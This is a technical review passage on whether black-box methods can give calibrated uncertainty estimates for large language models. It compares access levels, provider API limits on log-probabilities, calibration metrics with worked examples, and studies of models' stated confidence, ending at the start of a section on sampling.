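# Can Black-Box Methods Give Calibrated Uncertainty for Large Language Models?

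## What is in dispute: kinds of access and kinds of calibration

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. People ask such models about drug interactions, case law and broken code, and the answers tend to be fluent whether or not they are correct, so it is hard to tell from the prose which ones are wrong. Uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a score, ideally the probability that the answer is correct. Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that when the score is low, a system can decline to answer, check the claim against an outside source, pass the question to a stronger model or hand it to a person.

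Researchers disagree about what information is needed to compute a trustworthy uncertainty estimate. Some use only the text the model returns. Others hold that the text contains too little information, and that one also needs the model's probabilities or internal vectors. Some of this disagreement is about terms. Papers differ on what counts as seeing only the text, and they use "calibrated" for different properties, even though a method can have one of these properties and completely lack another.

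### From question to text

Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, describe the steps that lead from a question to an answer. The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The vector at a given layer and token position is a hidden state. At the end of the stack, a linear map turns the hidden state at the last position into one score $z_i$ for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

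$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lowering it towards 0 concentrates them on the most likely tokens. A decoding rule then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The model appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

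Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compress the chain into one line, $y = f_{\text{decoding}}(P_{\mathcal{V}}(x,\theta))$. The input $x$ and the weights $\theta$ fix the token probabilities $P_{\mathcal{V}}$, and decoding turns those into the text $y$. The probability of a whole answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define it, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the answer has $T$ tokens, and $\pi_t$ is the probability the model gave to token number $t$ in view of the question and the tokens already written, then

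$$p(y \mid x) = \pi_1 \cdot \pi_2 \cdots \pi_T$$

Long answers get small products simply for being long, so researchers often use $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ instead.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.15. A user with white-box access has the weights and hidden states, and so can see everything the model computes, including the vectors that produced these probabilities. A user with grey-box access sees the returned text and the probabilities of some output tokens, in this case "Canberra" and 0.8. A user with black-box access sees only the returned text, "Canberra", but can send as many prompts as they pay for.

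A black-box user who can pay for repeated queries can roughly recover the probabilities that a grey-box user reads from a single reply. For example, they could ask the same question a hundred times at temperature 1 and see "Canberra" about eighty times and "Sydney" about fifteen. This works well for one-word answers but much less well for paragraphs, where no two replies match. Someone who has the weights can compute the probabilities and generate the text directly.

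No level of access directly gives the probability that an answer is *correct*. The 0.8 is the probability that the model writes "Canberra", and if the model sometimes writes "It is Canberra" instead, the answer's probability is split between two strings. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) criticises token-level methods in general for confusing confidence in a sequence of words with confidence in the answer those words express. A hidden state is even further from a probability of being right. It is a long list of numbers, and someone has to train a probe (a small classifier, usually linear) on labelled answers before it can be used to predict correctness. Stated confidence, where the user asks how sure the model is and it writes "80%", is already in the form of a probability, but it is also generated text. Every method therefore has to convert some signal into a probability of being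 right, and a weak result can come from that conversion as easily as from the signal.

### What the providers return

The provider of a commercial model decides which level of access a customer gets, and providers have recently been moving towards black-box access. Those that return token probabilities return them as logarithms, called log-probabilities or "logprobs". *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Google's Gemini models on the Vertex AI platform, saying that the model's reasoning "is no longer a black box". A developer later reported, in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests for log-probabilities from the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews had worked until that day and now produced an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on the same forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was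 a bug or a decision, and was told that it is intended and that the 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt reported that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

OpenAI ties access to log-probabilities to reasoning, the hidden working-out that its newer models generate before they answer. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from any request that does not set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so their users get only text. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject the setting, so they return no log-probabilities either unless the rule changed between versions. The policy is older than GPT-6. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted the API's error message for the GPT-5 series, that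 log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities, and the field for them in its replies is always empty.

So customers of several flagship models have no choice but to use black-box methods. A customer can get log-probabilities from GPT-6 Luna by turning reasoning off, but these are for the answer the model gives without reasoning, which may not be the answer the customer wants to score.

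The same documents also describe limits on what a text-only user can do. OpenAI tells developers to omit the temperature parameter whenever reasoning is on, and Anthropic's compatibility interface returns an error for any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. According to Wang and Zhang, many sampling methods measure uncertainty from a set of varied answers, then take the answer itself from a separate low-temperature run. These methods need a temperature control that the newest models do not offer. Anthropic's interface also returns exactly one answer per request, so each sample requires a separate request. OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens without showing them, so its users see only the last part of the text the model generated.

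Anyone who can host a model with public weights, such as Qwen3 or Llama 3.2, has white-box access to it. Researchers therefore use open models for experiments on hidden states, but much of the demand for uncertainty estimates comes from people who use closed models.

### Where papers draw the line

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses the three levels above. Ou and colleagues use only two, and count token probabilities as white-box access, along with hidden states, gradients and weights. Wang and Zhang also use two, and exclude both token scores and hidden states from black-box access. These differences matter because papers also disagree about which methods belong at which level.

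| Method | Kang and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Wang and Zhang | Hayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | grey-box | white-box | black-box | black-box |
| P(True) | black-box | white-box | — | — |
| Semantic density | black-box | white-box | — | — |
| Stated confidence | black-box | black-box | black-box | black-box |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and, in its original form, uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Semantic density scores an answer by how many probable sampled answers are close to it in meaning.

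All of these can run on text alone after a small change. One can count the samples in each group instead of adding up their probabilities, or ask the true-or-false question twenty times and count the replies. The label "black-box" may therefore be correct for one version of a method but not for another with the same name. Semantic density is the clearest example. Kang and colleagues list it as black-box, but the formula they print weights each sampled answer by its sequence probability, which GPT-6 Astra customers cannot obtain. Anyone who wants to know whether a method will run on a particular API has to check its formula.

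The labels are also vague about who has access and when. Ou and colleagues classify methods that fine-tune a model to write down its confidence as white-box, because fine-tuning changes the weights. That label fits the person doing the fine-tuning, but someone who later reads "70% sure" on a screen needs only the text.

Labelled examples (questions with known answers) are a further source of confusion, because they are a separate resource from access. Of the 35 methods that Kang and colleagues tabulate, seven rely on training, and all seven are grey-box or white-box. Comparing the white-box and black-box methods on that list therefore partly compares trained methods with untrained ones. Black-box methods can also be trained. Hayes and colleagues train an outside predictor on the text of questions and answers, and a black-box user with an answer key can do the same, or can add the model's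 replies to follow-up questions as extra inputs.

### What "calibrated" can mean

Measuring any kind of calibration requires, for each answer, a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and a judgement $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. $y_i$ is easy to determine for multiple-choice questions, short factual answers, mathematics and code that must pass tests, but not for essays, which is why nearly all the quantitative results in this field concern short answers.

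Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that get 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level $q$:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = q) = q$$

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers and does not show which individual answers are right. It is also specific to that population, so scores that are calibrated on trivia can be badly off on contract law.

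Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical scale. A score that ranges only from 0.96 to 0.99 may discriminate well, and so may a score that isn't a probability. Semantic entropy, for example, can exceed 1, and Wang and Zhang list it among the methods whose output must be converted before it can be read as a confidence.

Three metrics do most of the work. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin $B_m$:

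$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The AUROC is the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one. Writing $c^+$ for the confidence of a right answer and $c^-$ for that of a wrong one, and counting ties as half,

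$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense leave the term for ties out of their formula, but without it a score that never varies would get a value of 0 instead of 0.5.

Take 100 answers, 70 of them right, and four ways of attaching confidence to them.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
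|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.50 on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 on all 100 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on the first 50, 0.95 on the other 50 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

The constant confidence score of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Its ECE is 0 because confidence and accuracy are both 0.70 in the only occupied bin. Its Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$.

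Splitting the answers into one group with confidence 0.90 and another with confidence 0.50 keeps the ECE at 0, since each group's accuracy matches its confidence, but the score now helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. There are $70 \times 30 = 2100$ ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in $45 \times 25 = 1125$ pairs, the two are equal in $45 \times 5 + 25 \times 25 = 850$, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the remaining 125. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is $(1125 + 425)/2100 \approx 0.74$.

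The last row of the table has the same AUROC because it ranks the answers in the same way, but its numbers are much too high. Anyone with labelled examples can easily correct this by replacing 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.95 with 0.50, an adjustment called recalibration. The constant 0.95 can also be recalibrated, to 0.70, but it still can't separate right answers from wrong ones because every answer gets the same value.

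The Brier score registers both properties, and a standard identity shows how. If group $k$ holds $n_k$ answers, all with confidence $c_k$ and with accuracy $a_k$, and overall accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{separation}} \;+\; a(1-a)$$

The final term is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ in all four rows. For the two-group score, subtracting $0.2^2 = 0.04$ for separation gives a Brier score of 0.17. For the constant 0.95, adding $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ for miscalibration gives 0.2725. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. A score of 0.17 is fair at 70% accuracy, but at 95% accuracy it would be worse than that of a constant 0.95.

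Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the bins. If the two groups' confidences are swapped, the answers that are 90% right get confidence 0.50 and the answers that are 50% right get 0.90. With separate bins the ECE is 0.40, as it should be. With one wide bin, average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is 0. Published results seldom use a single bin, but their bin counts differ, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that authors rarely justify their choice.

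As the table shows, a method can push its ECE towards zero by predicting the model's average accuracy every time, which requires an estimate of that average but no information about individual answers. Hayes and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested confidence scores on 1,953 held-out responses. The models' raw stated confidence had an ECE of 0.299 and an AUROC of 0.610. Recalibration with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to labelled examples, reduced the ECE to 0.009 but raised the AUROC only to 0.644. Their own outside predictor had an ECE of 0.107, roughly twelve times higher than that of the recalibrated confidence, but its AUROC was 0.863 and its Brier score was better, at 0.164 against 0.231. Ranking the two by ECE alone would favour the recalibrated confidence, even though the outside predictor is more useful for almost any practical purpose.

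With labelled examples from the right population, an observer can recalibrate a method's scores at any level of access, so the dispute over access is about how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Without such examples, the numerical scale itself is in doubt, and access to hidden states does not obviously help, since a probe also needs labels. Much of the literature measures only separation. In the table that Ou and colleagues compile, most methods that compare sampled answers are evaluated only on "ranking". A claim that such a method "works" is therefore a claim about separation, and it does not imply that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct.

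### The positions

One position is that a model's outputs are enough to calibrate its uncertainty. Wang and Zhang give the practical argument that black-box estimation is often the only option, because the internal signals of many commercial models are unavailable. They tested 24 black-box methods on four models and found no single best one, though methods that combine several signals did well under most conditions. A more principled argument is that repeated sampling exposes the model's distribution over answers, labelled examples can calibrate the resulting scores, and a separate predictor can estimate from an answer's content whether it is correct. On this view, even full access to the model would not catch most of the remaining errors.

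The opposing position is that trustworthy confidence estimates require access to the model's internals. Information can be lost at each step in producing text, and a model may compute something that tracks correctness but never appears in its output. Kang and colleagues describe white-box signals as stronger, and Ou and colleagues expect more precise estimates from them. But in Ou and colleagues' own experiments with 21 methods and five models, the best overall performers were Deg and EigV, which only compare sampled answers with one another. This shows that more access doesn't guarantee better estimates, but it doesn't refute the position, because comparing particular methods doesn't measure how much information the hidden states contain. Some researchers go beyond experiments and claim to prove that text alone cannot be enough.

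Another position is that calibration can come from training. The developer has the weights, the training data and the answer keys, and can train the model until the confidence it writes matches its accuracy, so that the user only has to read it. Ou and colleagues describe one such method, SaySelf, which builds training examples from the inconsistencies among a model's sampled lines of reasoning and then applies reinforcement learning with a reward that penalises confident mistakes. If this works, the user's lack of access matters much less, and calibration depends mainly on whether the developer did the training and whether its effects last on unfamiliar questions. Outsiders have little evidence about either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens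 of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results.

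## Asking the model how confident it is

The simplest black-box method is to ask the model to state its confidence. This takes one query and needs neither log-probabilities nor a temperature setting, so it works even on models that return only text. The stated confidence has been close to the model's actual accuracy for some models and tasks, but almost uninformative for others.

### Ways of asking

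The simplest approach is to ask the model for its answer and a confidence score together. *Confidence Bench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), uses a typical prompt, which requires a whole number from 0 to 100, with 100 defined as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested several other formats, which change what the model writes before it gives the number. In one, the model first reasons step by step. In another, called self-probing, the model sees the finished answer in a new conversation and estimates how likely it is to be correct, on the theory that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. In a multi-step format, the model gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and these are multiplied together. Five steps at 95% give $0.95^5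 \approx 0.77$, so long arguments get lower scores even if the model writes 95% every time.

The user can also ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, and keep the most probable one. For the capital of Australia, a model might write "Canberra, 80%; Sydney, 15%". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) took this idea from psychology experiments in which people became less overconfident when they considered alternatives.

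A model can also express its confidence in words instead of numbers. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted each phrase to a probability using either a survey of 123 people or the share of answers with that phrase that were right on labelled questions, which is a form of recalibration. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead told models to hedge in ordinary prose and had a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, score how certain the prose sounded. In the examples they gave the second model, an answer that opens with "I think" scores 0.8 and an admission of ignorance scores 0.

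### The first results, 2022 and 2023

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) expected that a model would need training before its stated confidence meant anything. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of problem. If GPT-3 got 30% of a type right, they labeled every answer of that type 30%, including the correct ones.

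They then tested the model on two unfamiliar kinds of problem. One had several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, and the other involved multiplication and division. They compared stated confidence with the answer's token probability, with the probability of the word "True" after further fine-tuning, and with a constant chosen on the training set. These are the Brier scores:

| Score | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
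|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence clearly did best on the first set, where token probability is at a disadvantage because the model has to divide its probability among many correct primes. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse than both token-based scores and no better than the constant. The experiment therefore showed that a model can learn to write useful confidence estimates, but not that they are generally better than token probabilities.

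By 2023 the models people used had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains the model towards answers that people prefer. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that this training damaged calibration. The model's token probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions matched its accuracy closely before the training and much less well after it. Tian and colleagues showed similar damage in Llama 2 70B. They attribute this to the training pushing probability onto the preferred answer instead of spreading it according to how often each answer occurs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this with three versions of one Mistral 7B model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version trained on pairs of better and worse answers was significantly miscalibrated.

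All of this concerns token probabilities. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence suffers equally, and found that it often does not. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 70B on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). GPT-4's ECE was as follows:

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
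| Model probability | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One answer and a number | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four answers, a number for each | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for several candidates accounted for most of the improvement on the harder sets. Asking for written reasoning first did not help. The older Claude 1 was an exception to the main result, since on SciQ its single stated confidence had an ECE of 0.265, compared with 0.216 for its model probability.

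Tian and colleagues estimated the "model probability" in this comparison by drawing ten answers to each question and taking the share that agreed with the most common one, because the providers did not return log-probabilities. The experiment therefore compared two black-box methods and doesn't show that stated confidence beats the log-probabilities a grey-box user would see. The gain from stated confidence was also mostly in calibration. On a measure of how useful the scores are for choosing which answers to keep, GPT-4's model probability did slightly better on TriviaQA than the single stated number, 0.950 against 0.937.

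Xiong and colleagues reported worse results on a wider range of tasks, from arithmetic to professional law. The models they tested gave confidence scores mostly between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of five. With the plain prompt, average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.513 to 0.627. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly and gave 100% confidence on every one. Its ECE was therefore low, at 0.064, but its scores did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

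The same paper found a "narrow" gap in AUROC between black-box methods (0.522) and white-box ones (0.605). The gap is narrow because both performed poorly. Chance is 0.5, and the white-box score was almost five times as far above it as the black-box score. The paper is still a common source for the claim that black-box methods are nearly as good as white-box ones.

### Eighty models on one exam

Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. They took three confidence scores from a single response by each model, using the number it stated, the hedging in its explanation as scored by the judge model, and a token probability. On average, the hedging score beat the next-best method by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC, though results varied a good deal between models.

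| Model | Accuracy | ECE: number | ECE: hedging | ECE: tokens | AUROC: number | AUROC: hedging | AUROC: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 0.880 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.048 | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.846 | 0.055 | 0.094 | — | 0.776 | 0.741 | — |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.684 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.119 | 0.118 | — | 0.755 | 0.747 | — |
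| Grok 3 | 0.774 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4o | 0.726 | 0.208 | 0.194 | 0.125 | 0.706 | 0.728 | 0.646 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.570 |

Hedging's advantage in this comparison may not hold in general. The token score averages over the whole response, including the explanation, so it partly measures how predictable the prose was. Hedging's high AUROC in very small models is also partly an artefact. Tao and colleagues found that these models often ignored the instructions, and that the judge gave low confidence to such responses, which also tended to be wrong. In addition, 17% of responses were excluded because no answer or confidence could be extracted from them.

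The table also shows that stated confidence varies little with a model's overall ability. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the ECE to the accuracy gives the average confidence. (In other cases the sum is an upper limit.) The sum is about 91% for Qwen3 0.6B, 93% for GPT-4o, 90% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 97% for GPT-4.1. Accuracy in the table ranges from 25% to 88%, while the implied average confidence stays between about 86% and 97%. A large part of the difference in ECE between models therefore comes from differences in their accuracy.

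In Tao and colleagues' full results, tuning lowered the ECE of the stated number but raised the ECE of the token probability in all six pairs of base and tuned models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the ECE of the stated number fell from 0.335 to 0.266, while that of the token probability rose from 0.270 to 0.292. These results are less uniform than their summary, in which they write that tuning improved all three scores in the Qwen3 family. The pattern fits the GPT-4 report and Tian and colleagues, and it suggests that the same training can make the stated number more usable while damaging the token probability as a signal of confidence.

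### Commercial models in 2026

*Confidence Bench* tested 15 commercial models three times each on 200 private four-option questions. A quarter were spatial puzzles, a quarter were precise calculations, and a quarter asked for a specific word from a well-known text. The rest asked about things only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question.

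The last column below gives $a(1-a)$, the Brier score each model would have got by writing its average accuracy every time.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
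| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.758 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.721 | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.705 | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.749 | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
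| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare each model with someone who guesses at random and always writes 25%, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models do worse than that. The constant is a fairer comparison, because it takes each model's accuracy into account. By that standard Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is far worse than uninformative, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly so, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about level. Claude Opus 4.6 has the largest advantage of any model over its constant, about 0.08, roughly twice that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, although their Brier scores are equal.

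The mix of questions makes confidence ratings look more informative if a model can tell one type of question from another. Most of the models got the calculations right with high confidence, and on the unknowable questions they tended to give 25%, the figure the prompt suggests for a guess. A model can separate many of its right answers from its wrong ones just by giving a high number for arithmetic and 25% for unknowable questions, without noticing a mistake in any particular calculation. That ability is useful, but it differs from finding the wrong answers among questions that look alike.

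*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) studied a task where the questions do look alike. Ten commercial models judged whether statements were faithful to a source text and gave a confidence for each verdict. Hsiao calls five of the models pre-2025 and five post-2025, although the older group includes some released in 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a plain prompt that explained the confidence scale, the newer models were barely better calibrated than the older ones, with an average calibration error of 0.110 compared with 0.113.

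Hsiao then added to the prompt a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and a request to argue both sides before deciding. Average calibration error fell to 0.067 in the older group and 0.079 in the newer one. The longer prompt lowered the older models' balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on true and on false items) by 1.8 percentage points, while the newer models' verdicts stayed as accurate as before. Nearly all the calibration gain came from the warning. Since the warning is the same for every item, it gives the model no information about which verdicts are wrong, and the size of its effect shows how much the models' numerical confidence depends on the wording of the prompt.

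In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions that required combining facts from several of them, with three attempts at each question. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of its answers were correct. When Sánchez hid the same evidence among irrelevant documents, the model reported at least 90% confidence in 118 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.4%, and 81.4% of them were correct.

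Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better. When given only the relevant documents, it gave 97 answers a confidence of 90% or more, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Its 20 answers with confidence in the 80s were right 65% of the time, so it was overconfident in that range, but its lower confidence still identified answers that were more likely to be wrong.

Sánchez's automatic grader probably exaggerated the models' overconfidence, because it sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. A matcher that accepted more formats changed 46 verdicts across the six models, all from wrong to right. These were about 3% of all answers, which is much less than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy. However, Sánchez finds that the share of wrong answers given with high confidence depends heavily on the grading.

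An easier test in the same paper helps explain the result. On a quiz about reading charts, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.9% confidence and got 97.1% right, so on that test alone it would have looked almost perfectly calibrated. Its confidence was nearly the same on the documents, and only its accuracy changed. Fable 5's average confidence didn't follow task difficulty either. It was 89% on the quiz, where the model got 97% right, and about 92% on the documents, where it got 89% right.

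### Does the model report what it knows?

Apart from these scores, one argument for using stated confidence is that a model that can answer a question has presumably also computed something about how reliable the answer is, and can describe this in words as it does other things. A user who sees only the model's text could then learn about that internal signal by asking. This works only if the model does compute an estimate of its own reliability, and if the number it writes comes from that estimate rather than from habits picked up from human text, such as favoring 90 and 95.

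*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives evidence that a model's stated confidence comes from a real internal computation. The paper traced this computation in open models, including Gemma 3 27B, by altering, swapping and blocking hidden states at chosen positions. The model collects information from the answer's tokens at the first position after the answer, then moves it to the position where it writes the number. It therefore computes its confidence while answering, before anyone asks for it. The stored information also explains much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not.

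But a signal that the model really computes may not be an estimate of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what stated confidence tracks. Each of eight models first answered a question and stated its confidence. In a separate step, the model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". The study measured how well the stated confidence predicted that choice and whether the answer was right.

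The model's stated confidence predicted its choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. For token probabilities, measured in the four models that answered without reasoning, the average difference was only 0.015. Token probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

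Part of such a gap could arise mechanically. If stated confidence is a genuine but imprecise estimate of correctness, and the model withholds an answer whenever that estimate falls below some level, the estimate will predict the choice better than it predicts correctness, because it determines the choice. To control for this, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed from token probability everything that stated confidence could account for, the remainder still predicted correctness, at 0.69.

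This doesn't quite prove that the models have a separate "willingness to commit". If the same error inflates the stated number and affects the later choice, the remainder would still predict that choice. The distinction matters little to a user, because under either explanation a substantial part of the number carries no information about whether the answer is right. Kumaran also found the imbalance inside Gemma 4, where a probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted the later choice far better than it predicted correctness.

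The result has limits that matter for the dispute over access. It concerns how well the scores rank answers by likely correctness, not whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Every model also withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so a number that tracks commitment still tracks correctness a little. And the advantage of token probabilities did not carry over to reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the probability of the final token reveals little about earlier uncertainty.

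### Where newer models have improved

Defenders of stated confidence can reply that much of the evidence against it comes from old models. Brier scores on *Confidence Bench* have improved substantially, falling from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three versions of Claude Opus, from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145 over three versions of Claude Sonnet, and from 0.213 to 0.103 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The advantage over the constant baseline also grew, from about 0.03 to 0.08 for Opus, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is an exception, with the worst score of all despite being newer than the Gemini 2.5 models.

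Reasoning also improves calibration, partly by making the model more accurate. In Tao and colleagues' results, turning reasoning on for Qwen3 14B cut the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.266 to 0.096. Accuracy rose from 63% to 83%, while implied average confidence rose from 90% to about 93%, so the gap between them shrank because the model got more answers right. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose only from 0.704 to 0.750.

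The gains are also uneven across tasks. Tao and colleagues found AUROCs more than 10% higher in subjects they class as reasoning, such as mathematics and physics, than in knowledge subjects such as law and history. Even in formal reasoning, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that many models were miscalibrated, mostly overconfident, when filling gaps in equational proofs. Hsiao's plain prompt shows no improvement between generations for judging faithfulness to a source. The gap Kumaran measured between predicting commitment and predicting correctness was no smaller in the reasoning models than in the others.

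## Sampling several answers and measuring agreement

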